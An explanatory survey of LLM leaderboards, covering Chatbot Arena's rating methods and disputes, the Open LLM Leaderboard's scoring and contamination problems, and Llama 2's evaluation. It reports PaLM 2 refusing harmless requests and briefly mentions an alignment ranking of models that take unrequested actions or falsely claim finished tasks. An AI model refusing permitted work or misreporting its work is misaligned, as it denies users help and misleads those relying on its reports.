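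PaLM 2 often refused to answer. LMSYS estimated that refusals caused about 31% of its losses to models outside the top four. Some of the prompts it refused were harmless, such as simple factual questions or requests to imitate a computer terminal. PaLM 2 also tended to refuse non-English questions, and it ranked 16th of 17 models on non-English conversations.

LMSYS acknowledged this as a flaw in the method, because casual users were more likely to punish a refusal than a subtle error. A model that guesses confidently could therefore beat one that declines to answer when unsure. The Berkeley group's crowd workers had shown a similar weakness when rating imitation models. LMSYS added that visitors asked few questions hard enough to separate the best models, and that ordinary users often couldn't tell which answer to a hard question was better. In a 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues found that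 the votes agreed well with expert ratings. This agreement supports the votes as a measure of which answers people prefer, but experts can also prefer an answer because it is well presented.

### From online Elo to Bradley-Terry

In December 2023, when Chatbot Arena had over 130,000 votes and more than 40 models, the team changed how it calculated ratings. It had used online Elo, which updates the ratings after every vote, so the order of the votes matters. Suppose two models start at 1000 and K, which sets how fast ratings change, is 32. Model A wins the first match, which moves the ratings to 1016 for A and 984 for B. Model B wins the second and gains 17.5 points, more than A gained, because it had the lower rating. B now has 1001.5 and A has 998.5, although each has won once.

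Giving recent results more weight makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline, but a downloaded model stays the same, and the Arena team had the full record of votes. To reduce the effect of vote order, the team had been shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the results. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023), this gave stable ratings but margins of error that were too wide.

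The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, estimates all the ratings together. Each model has a strength ξ, and the probability that A beats B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

This is the same curve as Elo's in different units, with one unit of ξ equal to about 174 Elo points. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The order of the votes doesn't affect the result. To estimate the margins of error, the team drew random samples from the votes and repeated the calculation on each. Models with fewer votes now had visibly wider margins.

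The order of the models hardly changed, but Bradley-Terry removed the drop that strong newcomers had caused, because it estimates only the differences between models. The organisers choose the zero point, and the formulas in the 2024 paper set one model's strength to zero. The paper also describes a ranking that allows for uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

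Bradley-Terry assumes that a model's strength never changes, which is doubtful for models that companies keep updating. The team therefore separated the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which it had combined. To its surprise, the older version was rated 49 points higher, which predicts a 57% win rate against the newer one. The Arena had retired the older version in June, so the two versions had been compared with different models and perhaps judged by different kinds of visitors. The team brought the older version back, and after 1,000 new votes its results still held up.

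By the December ranking, the best open models had also roughly caught up in voters' ratings with GPT-3.5, the product that Vicuna's makers had compared theirs with in March. Tulu 2 70B had 1105 points and Yi-34B had 1102, compared with 1112 for the June version of GPT-3.5. A 7-point gap means an expected score of 49% for the lower-rated model. GPT-4 Turbo was still well ahead at 1217.

### Separating style from content

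By the summer of 2024, the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked very high, while Claude ranked lower than many of its users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributed this largely to the length and markdown formatting of responses. The ranking changed after LMSYS corrected for both.

The correction, called style control, adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = ξ_A − ξ_B + β × (style of A − style of B)

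Each feature has its own such term, with a β that measures how much the feature affects votes. The strengths that remain are estimates of how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. If a model's style added 0.3 to its log-odds in a typical match, removing that advantage would lower its score by about 52 points. AlpacaEval's correction, introduced five months earlier, works on the same principle but estimates the effect of length separately for each model, while style control estimates one effect for all models.

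Like AlpacaEval's correction, style control can take away credit that a strong model earned by writing more thorough answers. It also covers only the features someone thought to include. In 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended it to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer Arena models had become more expressive.

### The version of Llama 4 that Meta tuned for voters

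In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one called Maverick took second place on the Arena. Visitors had voted on a version named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised to appeal to human judges. The version that developers could download was different.

In a response reprinted by Willison (2025), the organisers said that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the matches, said they would add the downloadable version, and promised to revise their rules.

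Surge AI, which competes with the Arena by selling evaluation data, published one of the special version's answers. When a user asked what time it was, the model replied with bulleted options, bold text and emoji but did not answer. Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The example shows the problem with the special version well, but the 52% is harder to interpret. Surge AI had a commercial reason to find fault, and people often disagree about which of two good answers is better. In the MT-Bench study, two experts chose different winners in about a fifth of cases even with ties left out.

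### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and the organisers' reply

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a much broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined records of 2 million matches and 243 models and concluded that the Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models the Arena ranks. They acknowledged this and explained that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open models appeared in few matches.

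The organisers published a reply that accepted some recommendations and disputed several of the findings. They had by then renamed the project LMArena, and they later shortened the name to Arena.

**Private testing.** Before a release, companies can test unnamed versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and see their scores. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, and none from university laboratories. Meta had 16 more on a separate ranking for models that read images. A company could test many versions and publish only the best score.

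The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. If a company tested 27 identical models, each with a margin of error of 20 points, the best would score about 20 points above its true rating by luck alone. A 20-point difference corresponds to about three percentage points of win rate, which is small for a user but can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

Singh's team demonstrated the effect by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of a real difference. That is correct, since the copies were identical, but a company allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained four places. The team also tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models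 in between.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. In the revised paper's simulation, testing 20 private versions raised the best score by about 50 points. The original paper had put the gain at about 100 points for only 10 versions, and that figure remains in one of the revised paper's summaries. Arena objected that these numbers depended on the researchers' assumption about how much the versions would vary. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank towards zero as new votes came in.

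Arena's simulated figure covers only luck, which disappears as new votes come in. The larger simulated figure also includes real differences in how much voters like each version, and those remain. Arena argued that helping a company find its best model is "a good thing" and part of what a benchmark is for. This is reasonable if the voters' favourite is also the best model for other users, but that was hard to assume after Llama 4. Luck also matters most on the day of release, when a model has the fewest votes and the most press attention.

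**Equal access.** Singh's team said that the Arena had an unstated policy of letting selected companies test many versions. Arena answered that any developer could submit as many as its systems could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also pointed to rules it had published in March 2024, which described anonymous testing with results shared privately and the developer free to withdraw (LMSYS, 2024). But in the same reply Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple versions, so developers had apparently been left to find out for themselves that they could test many at once.

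A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every request that Arena visitors send to it. Singh's team estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Another 8.9% went to 41 models whose developers had released more than the weights. Arena objected that the critics had put the share of open models at 8.8% when it was actually 40.9%. But the 8.8% covers only the models released with more than their weights. With the open-weight models included, the total in the published paper is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

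The imbalance came partly from how often the site showed each model. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of matches, while the highest share for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. LMArena (2025) had said the same about new models. This practice is sensible for a popular website, but it gives leading companies more data about what voters ask.

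To test whether Arena data helps, Singh's team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, so the Arena data had not improved their general knowledge.

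The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Arena pointed out that nobody had measured such a gain on the Arena itself, since Arena-Hard uses fixed questions and a model judge. The experiment also doesn't show that Arena data was special, because conversations from another chat site might have helped as well. The other training data covered instruction following, several languages, mathematics and code.

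There is separate evidence that developers can prepare for the Arena's questions, because many visitors ask the same things. About 20% of the requests sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025 were exact or near copies of others from the same month, and 7.3% of the requests from December appeared again word for word in January.

**Retired models.** The Arena listed 47 models as retired, but Singh's team found that 205 of the 243 models it studied had almost stopped appearing in matches. These included 80% of the proprietary models and 88% to 89% of the open ones, a smaller imbalance than in the data.

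Retiring models can distort a Bradley-Terry ranking because the questions change over time. The share of requests in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the rating of a multilingual model retired in 2023 doesn't reflect that growth. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the order of all four. The researchers chose the simulated models' strengths to bring out the problem, so the simulation shows that such errors can happen but not how large they were on the real site. Arena did not dispute that retiring models can distort the ranking, and it promised to mark retired models clearly.

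Arena also promised to label a released model's score "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 versions at once. The label would stay until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. The researchers had asked for stricter rules. They wanted Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit each company to a small number at a time, such as three.

### A company paid by the developers it ranks

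The dispute mattered because so much money depended on the ranking. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. The Arena itself raised $100 million within weeks, in May 2025, at a valuation of $600 million, and another $150 million in January 2026 at $1.7 billion, according to Bort (2026) in *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*.

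Arena earns its income from a service, launched in September 2025, that sells detailed analyses of models' performance to AI developers and other businesses. Its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by June. That month, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) described the ranking as one that every major lab used. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) lists Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz among the investors.

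The ranking therefore belongs to a company that earns money from the developers it ranks, a conflict of interest that TechCrunch highlighted in its headline, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Voters still don't know which models they are judging, so a paying customer cannot simply buy votes. But the organisers decide which models appear, how often, and how the score corrects for style, choices that Singh's team had questioned. In the October funding announcement, Arena presented itself as the neutral third party that AI evaluation needs.

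That month it also published an alignment ranking. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, the ranking covers whether a model takes actions the user did not request, attributes statements to the wrong source, or claims to have finished a task when it has not. A visitor judging by appearances would easily miss the last of these. OpenAI's models took several of the top places, while Claude Opus 5.5 ranked sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

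Arena's rules for unreleased models are now much stricter about the kind of problem that arose with Llama 4. Under the version last updated on 30 April 2026, a developer that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can retest. The developer must also give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that a model released early on the site must become generally available within two weeks of its score, and the score counts as preliminary until then.

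These rules stop a company from advertising the score of a model that nobody else can use, but not from testing several versions and releasing the one voters like most. Arena still presents this testing as a benefit, telling visitors that their votes on models with code names can influence "which models move forward". It also says that developers test different numbers of versions.

Luck can inflate the top scores on other benchmarks too. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated the size of this effect on 14 public benchmarks. Correcting for it lowered the first-place score by more than one percentage point on seven of them, and on 12 the evidence was too weak to distinguish the leader from at least one other model.

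Researchers seem to use public leaderboards even though they distrust them. All eight computer scientists interviewed in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) said they distrusted the order of models on these leaderboards, but all eight still used it to narrow down which models to try. For the final choice, they relied more on colleagues' recommendations.

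## Open LLM Leaderboard: one benchmark, three scores

In 2023 Hugging Face, the company behind the main website for sharing open models, started the Open LLM Leaderboard. It ran every model on the same public tests and marked the answers against a key, so it needed neither voters nor a model judge. The scores could still be disputed. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B on the leaderboard's version of MMLU but lost to it on the original version, even though both versions used the same questions.

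### How the ranking worked

A team at Hugging Face tried to compare published models and found it nearly impossible, because developers often gave scores without the code behind them or used whatever prompt suited their own model best. So the team decided to run all the models itself, with the same questions in the same order, as Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains.

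Anyone could submit a publicly downloadable model. Hugging Face tested it automatically when it had spare computing capacity, then published the scores and the detailed results. According to its *FAQ*, Hugging Face left out closed models because their owners can change them without notice, which would make the scores impossible to reproduce.

The test software, the LM Evaluation Harness, came from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia. At first the leaderboard ranked models by their average score on four of the harness's tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC (a set of school science questions), and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene.

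None of these tests measured how well a model could hold a conversation. But submitting a model was free, and the scores came from someone other than its developer. Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, an interview with lead maintainer Clémentine Fourrier, calls the leaderboard the de facto standard for open models. More than 2 million people visited the leaderboard in ten months.

### Falcon against LLaMA

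Falcon-40B, released in May 2023 by the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, soon ranked above the LLaMA models on the leaderboard. Users then noticed that LLaMA-65B scored only 48.8% on MMLU there, though Meta had reported 63.4%. Some suspected that Falcon's lead came from the evaluation software. Hugging Face investigated by running eight base models through three programs meant to measure MMLU performance: the Harness, the original code from the Berkeley group that wrote the test, and HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the results, shown here in percent.

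| Model | Harness | HELM | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 52.7 | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 48.8 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 45.7 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 37.7 | 47.1 | 47.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 35.0 | 27.8 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 34.2 | 33.9 | 35.1 |
| RedPajama 7B | 34.0 | 27.5 | 26.9 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 33.3 | 25.6 | 26.2 |

Falcon-40B led LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points on MMLU with the Harness, but with the original code it trailed by 7.8 points and also fell behind LLaMA-33B. LLaMA-65B's own score differed by almost 15 points between the two programs. Chance cannot explain differences this large, since an MMLU score has a standard error of only about 0.4 points.

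The order of the models depended on which code was used to score them. In the table, Falcon-7B narrowly beat LLaMA-7B with the Harness, but with the original code it scored little better than random guessing and LLaMA-7B was almost ten points ahead. This contradicts one user's argument that the absolute numbers didn't matter because every model got the same prompt and the order would stay the same.

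### One question, three verdicts

All three programs give the model five solved questions, then the new question with its four options and the word "Answer:". The prompts differ slightly in wording, for example in whether the options come under the heading "Choices". The programs differ more in how they determine which option counts as the model's answer.

One MMLU question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which also lets us calculate the probability of a longer text. The probabilities below are an invented example for this question.

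| Option | Letter | Text after the letter | Letter and text together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 (correct) | 20% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| B. only in the presence of insulin | 12% | 0.1% | 0.012% |
| C. via hexokinase | 5% | 0.05% | 0.0025% |
| D. via monocarboxylic acid transporters | 3% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |

Suppose also that the most likely next token is the word "Glucose", at 30%, rather than any of the four letters, because the model is about to write a full sentence.

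The original code compares only the probabilities of the four letters. A has the highest, so the model gets the point, and "Glucose" doesn't affect the score.

HELM makes the model write its answer. The model writes "Glucose" instead of the letter A, so it gets no point. Hugging Face illustrated the same problem with a model whose most likely answer was "Zygote". The five solved questions make such replies less likely by showing the model that it should answer with a letter.

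The Harness, in the version that Hugging Face first used, compared the probabilities of whole answers. For an answer made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ, it added up the logarithms of their probabilities:

log P(answer) = log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)

Each p is the probability of a token given the question and the tokens before it. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, as in the last column. B now wins by a factor of six, because "only in the presence of insulin" is a common phrase and "GLUT4" is a rare word. The model gets no point, although it had given the right letter the highest probability.

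Long answers are at a disadvantage because each extra token lowers the total. A program can correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. If the four answers have 10, 7, 5 and 9 tokens, the averages are −1.08, −1.29, −2.12 and −1.67. A then has the highest score again, and the model's answer is counted as correct.

Whole-answer scoring can also raise a model's score. GPT-NeoX scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when it had to choose a letter, but 33.3% with the Harness. It probably couldn't match letters to options reliably, but sometimes assigned a higher probability to the text of the right answer than to the others.

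HELM and the original code differed by at most 2.4 points on any of the eight models, so replies like "Zygote" were evidently rare once a model had seen five examples. Most of the disagreement among the three scores came from scoring whole answers.

### A second fault, and the repair

Whole-answer scoring may not explain all of LLaMA's losses. Falcon-40B scored only 3.1 points lower with the Harness than with the original code, while the three larger LLaMA models lost between 9 and 15. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion thread on the ranking's page, one user reported a bug in how the Harness split the prompt and the answer into tokens, which apparently affected only LLaMA models. The user estimated that fixing it would raise the LLaMA models' scores by about five points on average and put LLaMA-65B ahead of Falcon-40B's chat version. Hugging Face's explanation did not separate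 the effect of this bug from that of the scoring method.

People in the thread also cited a fourth program, which gave LLaMA-65B about 63% and Falcon-40B only 49%. Hugging Face's staff rejected it because it made models write their answers, whereas the original code compared probabilities. But HELM also makes models write their answers, and it gave Falcon-40B 57.1%, so the details of the prompt must have mattered too.

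In another thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported in some*, the person who had run MMLU for Meta's LLaMA paper posted the prompt, which the paper had not disclosed. A contributor who had worked on the Harness replied that the Harness followed common practice in language research by looking for the answer's text instead of its letter. The contributor added that the choice shouldn't matter, and that if it did, that was "a condemnation of our eval benchmarks". The complaint is reasonable, because someone who knows how glucose enters a cell can give either the letter or the words.

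Volunteers rewrote the Harness's MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face ran all the models again. The company concluded that MMLU results mean little unless the reader knows which program produced them.

A year later, Mai and Liang at Stanford ran into the same problem. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, they tested 25 models with one program and compared the results with the developers' published scores. All eight closed models scored lower than published. Claude 2.1 had the largest drop, 5.0 points, and GPT-4 dropped 4.0. Of the 17 open models, 13 scored slightly higher, and the only large drop was 3.5 points for Mistral 7B. Developers of closed models may have chosen more favourable prompts. Google, for example, used a special technique to get 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, then compared that with GPT-4's score from the ordinary five-example method. Gemini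 Ultra scored 83.7% with the ordinary method. But the standard prompt may also have lowered the closed models' scores. Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences, and Mai and Liang had to tell it to answer with a single letter.

### Fine-tunes, merges and flags

By June 2024 Hugging Face had evaluated more than 7,500 models, few of them new base models. Most developers made small changes to someone else's model, and some entries near the top had gone through more than 20 rounds of fine-tuning or merging.

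Merging combines the weights of two or more existing models. In its simplest form, each weight of the new model is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in its parents:

W = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each parent contributes. The parents need the same architecture and usually come from the same base model, since otherwise their weights don't correspond. Merging requires no training, so a hobbyist could make many versions, test them all and submit the best.

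A good merge can combine skills its parent models learned separately. But choosing among dozens of merges by their scores on public tests also favours those that happen to suit the test questions, even if no merge was trained on them. A merge can also inherit contamination from a parent without its maker knowing. Hugging Face put merges in a separate category and warned in its FAQ that their better test results don't always carry over to real use.

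Users could report a model that had been trained on test questions or copied from another model without credit, and Hugging Face would flag the entry. The submitter could then defend it in a public discussion. Hugging Face also recorded who had submitted each model. Some users plotted MMLU scores against model size to find entries with suspiciously high scores.

### For and against the ranking

SemiAnalysis, the consultancy that had published the leaked Google memo, criticized the ranking in late summer 2023, arguing that Hugging Face was hurting open development by encouraging people to build models that were "useless for real usage". SemiAnalysis's founder later said in an interview that people trained on the answers to TruthfulQA and then announced that they had matched GPT-4. The founder wanted Hugging Face to use much better tests or take the ranking down.

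Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* quotes both attacks and answers them. Its author, who worked at Hugging Face and had helped start the ranking, acknowledged this bias. According to the article, the ranking was mainly useful for discovering models. A model from an unknown developer starts with almost no downloads, and a small company or an independent researcher would have little chance of finding it without some basic test results. The author thought few readers were misled, because people who wanted a model for serious use tried it themselves and mostly looked at the base models. The ranking also gave the public access to scores that developers had not produced themselves.

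This is a good reason to use the ranking as a catalogue, but a weaker reason to trust the order of the models, which is what companies advertised. In September 2023 TII released Falcon 180B, which took first place by a small margin, and promoted it as the best of its kind. Interconnects called this a failure of messaging, since a narrow lead on a few benchmarks doesn't make a model better in general. The model's developers had a more complicated view of it. It had seen little code or mathematics in training, did better on some tests that the ranking didn't include, and was very good at chat in Interconnects' own trials. TII could have advertised the model's chat ability and its results on those other tests, but first place was easier to explain.

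### How far contamination could raise a score

The usual way to look for test questions in training data is to search for identical strings of words. In November 2023, Yang, Chiang and colleagues, including several of Vicuna's creators, showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* how easily a developer could get around this. They had GPT-4 reword every question in a test, checked that string matching did not detect the new versions, and trained models on them. For example, a question about ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became one about ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day".

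Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU after 16 training passes over the reworded questions, close to the 86.4% OpenAI reported for GPT-4. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the same model rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. CodeLlama 13B, a version of Llama 2 for programming, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Translating the MMLU questions into Chinese instead of rewording them raised Llama 2 13B's score almost as much, to 80.9%.

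These models had trained on almost nothing but the test, so the experiment shows what cheating could achieve but not what developers were doing. To find out how much training and test data overlapped in practice, Yang and colleagues built a better detector. For each test question, it finds the training examples closest in meaning, and GPT-4 then decides whether any is the same question in other words. On reworded and translated MMLU questions, the detector reached F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means no errors, while searching for ten identical words in a row scored 0.

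The detector found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming examples written by an OpenAI model. The overlap was probably accidental, since a model asked for simple programming exercises will produce some familiar ones. Tulu was trained on CodeAlpaca, so its coding score may have been somewhat too high. MathInstruct, a popular math dataset, overlapped with 15.4% of the test questions in MATH, a set of competition problems.

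The overlap with MMLU was much smaller. WizardLM's training data contained 75 of the roughly 14,000 questions. A model that went from answering half of those 75 correctly to answering all of them would gain less than 0.3 points on MMLU.

The detector needs the training data, and many developers whose models were ranked didn't publish theirs. Yang and colleagues called detection without that data an open problem. They recommended fresh questions that would be given to each model only once.

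### A fresh copy of a mathematics test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that researchers at the data company Scale AI designed to resemble GSM8K as closely as possible. People wrote all of them without help from language models, at a cost of about $180,000. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, and kept the problems private.

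A model that had learned to do school arithmetic should score about the same on both tests if they are equally hard. To check whether they were, the team asked annotators to find the one new problem among four old ones. The annotators succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test may have been slightly easier.

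The table gives results for some of the 63 models, in percent.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0 | 59.6 | −6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | −2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 75.0 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1.2 |

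The drop for Yi-6B-Chat is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral 7B's drop could be due to chance on its own, but nearly all the Mistral models did worse on the new test. The team also tested several little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many did substantially worse on the new problems, which suggests that their developers had improved the models' GSM8K scores more than their ability to solve such problems. The leading closed models showed almost no drop.

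Test questions in the training data were probably only part of the reason scores dropped. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop further, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign the text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also overfit by collecting data that resembles a test, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it. Choosing among merges by their test scores would also lead to overfitting.

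All the models with large drops still solved many problems they could not have seen before. The 8-point drop is far smaller than the 67 points that Yang's group gained on GSM8K by training on reworded questions, and smaller than the 15 points that LLaMA-65B had lost on MMLU because of the scoring software.

The prompt also strongly affected scores in this study. DeepSeek's 7B mathematics model scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with a slightly different one. It scored 3 points higher on the new problems than on GSM8K with the standard prompt, but 6 points lower with the other.

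### Version 2

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests, giving three reasons. Models were approaching human scores on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, so these tests no longer separated the best ones. Some developers had trained on data that included TruthfulQA and GSM8K, which had by then been added to the leaderboard. The tests also contained errors. Researchers had found wrong answers in MMLU's key, and the GSM8K program stopped reading each reply at the first colon, which cut off replies that used a colon to introduce their working. Several strong models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored zero for this reason.

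The new version had six harder tests:

- MMLU-Pro, a revised MMLU with ten options per question instead of four
- GPQA, science questions written by experts with doctorates
- MuSR, long puzzles such as murder mysteries
- the hardest problems from MATH
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as including a certain word
- BIG-Bench Hard, the reasoning puzzles on which Orca had matched ChatGPT

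Hugging Face also rescaled the scores so that random guessing earned 0 and a perfect result earned 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

Rescaling the scores can change the order of two models. Suppose one test asks for written answers and another offers two options per question, so that guessing earns 0 on the first and 50 on the second. Model A scores 0 and 52, and model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But A's 52 is hardly better than guessing and becomes 4, while B's 40 is worse than guessing and counts as 0. The rescaled averages are 2 for A and 5 for B, which makes more sense because only B showed any real ability.

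Scores fell sharply, with Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct leading at an average of 43.0, followed by Llama 3 70B Instruct at 36.7. Only about half of the old top ten stayed in roughly the same place. Part of the change came from which models were entered, because Hugging Face had started with models from well-known developers and had not yet tested most of the fine-tunes and merges. Hugging Face also let users vote on which submissions to run first and added a button that showed only models chosen by the maintainers.

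The new tests also had scoring problems. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes pointed out that the chat model scored much lower in mathematics than its base model. It had apparently given correct answers in a format that the scoring program didn't recognise. Hugging Face's staff confirmed that chat models often ignored the format of the solved examples in the prompt.

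In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored the mathematics answers of all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard's second version, using a program that recognises different ways of writing the same result (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). The average mathematics score rose by 4.66 points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. The problem was similar to the Falcon dispute twenty months earlier, but on a larger scale. Both times users could find the fault because Hugging Face had published the models' individual answers or the code that marked them.

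### Closure and what replaced it

Hugging Face retired the ranking a month later, in March 2025, after evaluating more than 11,000 models. In a post on the company's site, staff member burtenshaw wrote that it was more sustainable for many groups to "share the load" than to rely on one company to evaluate every model. The post recommended several other rankings and called Chatbot Arena the "first port of call". The dispute over Meta's specially tuned Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena began the following month.

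One developer objected that the other rankings mostly covered models from large providers, and that hobbyists now had nowhere to compare their own work. Chatbot Arena could hardly take over that role, since it needs thousands of votes to rank a model.

Saturated tests were a wider concern at the company. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, told a conference in London that it was getting harder to tell which model was best, Fortune reported. He expected future benchmarks to test how well models act on their own or perform in a particular use.

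The old results are still online, and since February 2026 the company has offered a different system. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) explains that each benchmark now has its own leaderboard, which gathers scores from individual models' pages. The first benchmarks included MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Every benchmark comes with a file that specifies how to run it, so others can repeat the test. Anyone can submit a score for any model and link to its source, and a badge marks results that someone has reproduced. The site records every change, a feature that InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) also emphasises.

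The new system gives up the main advantage of the old one, which was that Hugging Face ran every model itself under the same conditions. Scores now come from developers, papers and users, and a developer can hide results that others submit for its model. The badges and shared instructions should help, but only where someone repeats a test. Hugging Face acknowledged that the system won't stop anyone from training on test questions, but it hopes to show who ran each test, when and how.

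## How evaluation practice changed after 2023

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 with a human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, fifty times as many as in the Vicuna test. Researchers then worked out how large such comparisons need to be, though some influential tests still had only 30 questions. Evaluators also moved from judging chat answers to setting tasks that a program can check, and outside testers began to examine developers' claims that their models matched others, sometimes within days of a release.

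### Llama 2 against ChatGPT

In Meta's evaluation, three people rated each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the largest Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it lost 32.5%. Its win rate was therefore 52.6% excluding ties, or 51.8% counting each tie as half a win.

About 2,740 of the 4,000 comparisons had a winner, so the 95% interval around 52.6% runs from roughly 51% to 54%. The two models were nearly equal on these prompts. Vicuna's earlier result on 80 questions was compatible with anything from 34% to 56%.

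With so many prompts, sampling error was no longer the main source of uncertainty. Changing the system prompt, a standing instruction that a chat model receives before the user's request, moved Llama 2's win rate from 36% to 44%, while the margin of error on the 36% was about 1.5 points. Raters also agreed less when two models performed similarly. Their agreement, measured on a scale that corrects for chance as kappa does, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was near the lower end for the comparison with ChatGPT.

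Meta's team acknowledged that the prompts included no coding or reasoning, that people rated only the last answer of a conversation, and that different prompts or rater instructions could have changed the result. The lack of coding and reasoning prompts matters most. Earlier open models had been furthest behind in coding and mathematics, so the evaluation supports a claim of parity only for everyday requests.

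GPT-4 rated Llama 2 more favourably than people did. On a separate set of about 2,200 prompts, with the order of the answers randomly swapped, it chose the latest Llama 2 chat model over ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Meta's reward models, trained to predict human preferences, favoured Llama 2 even more.

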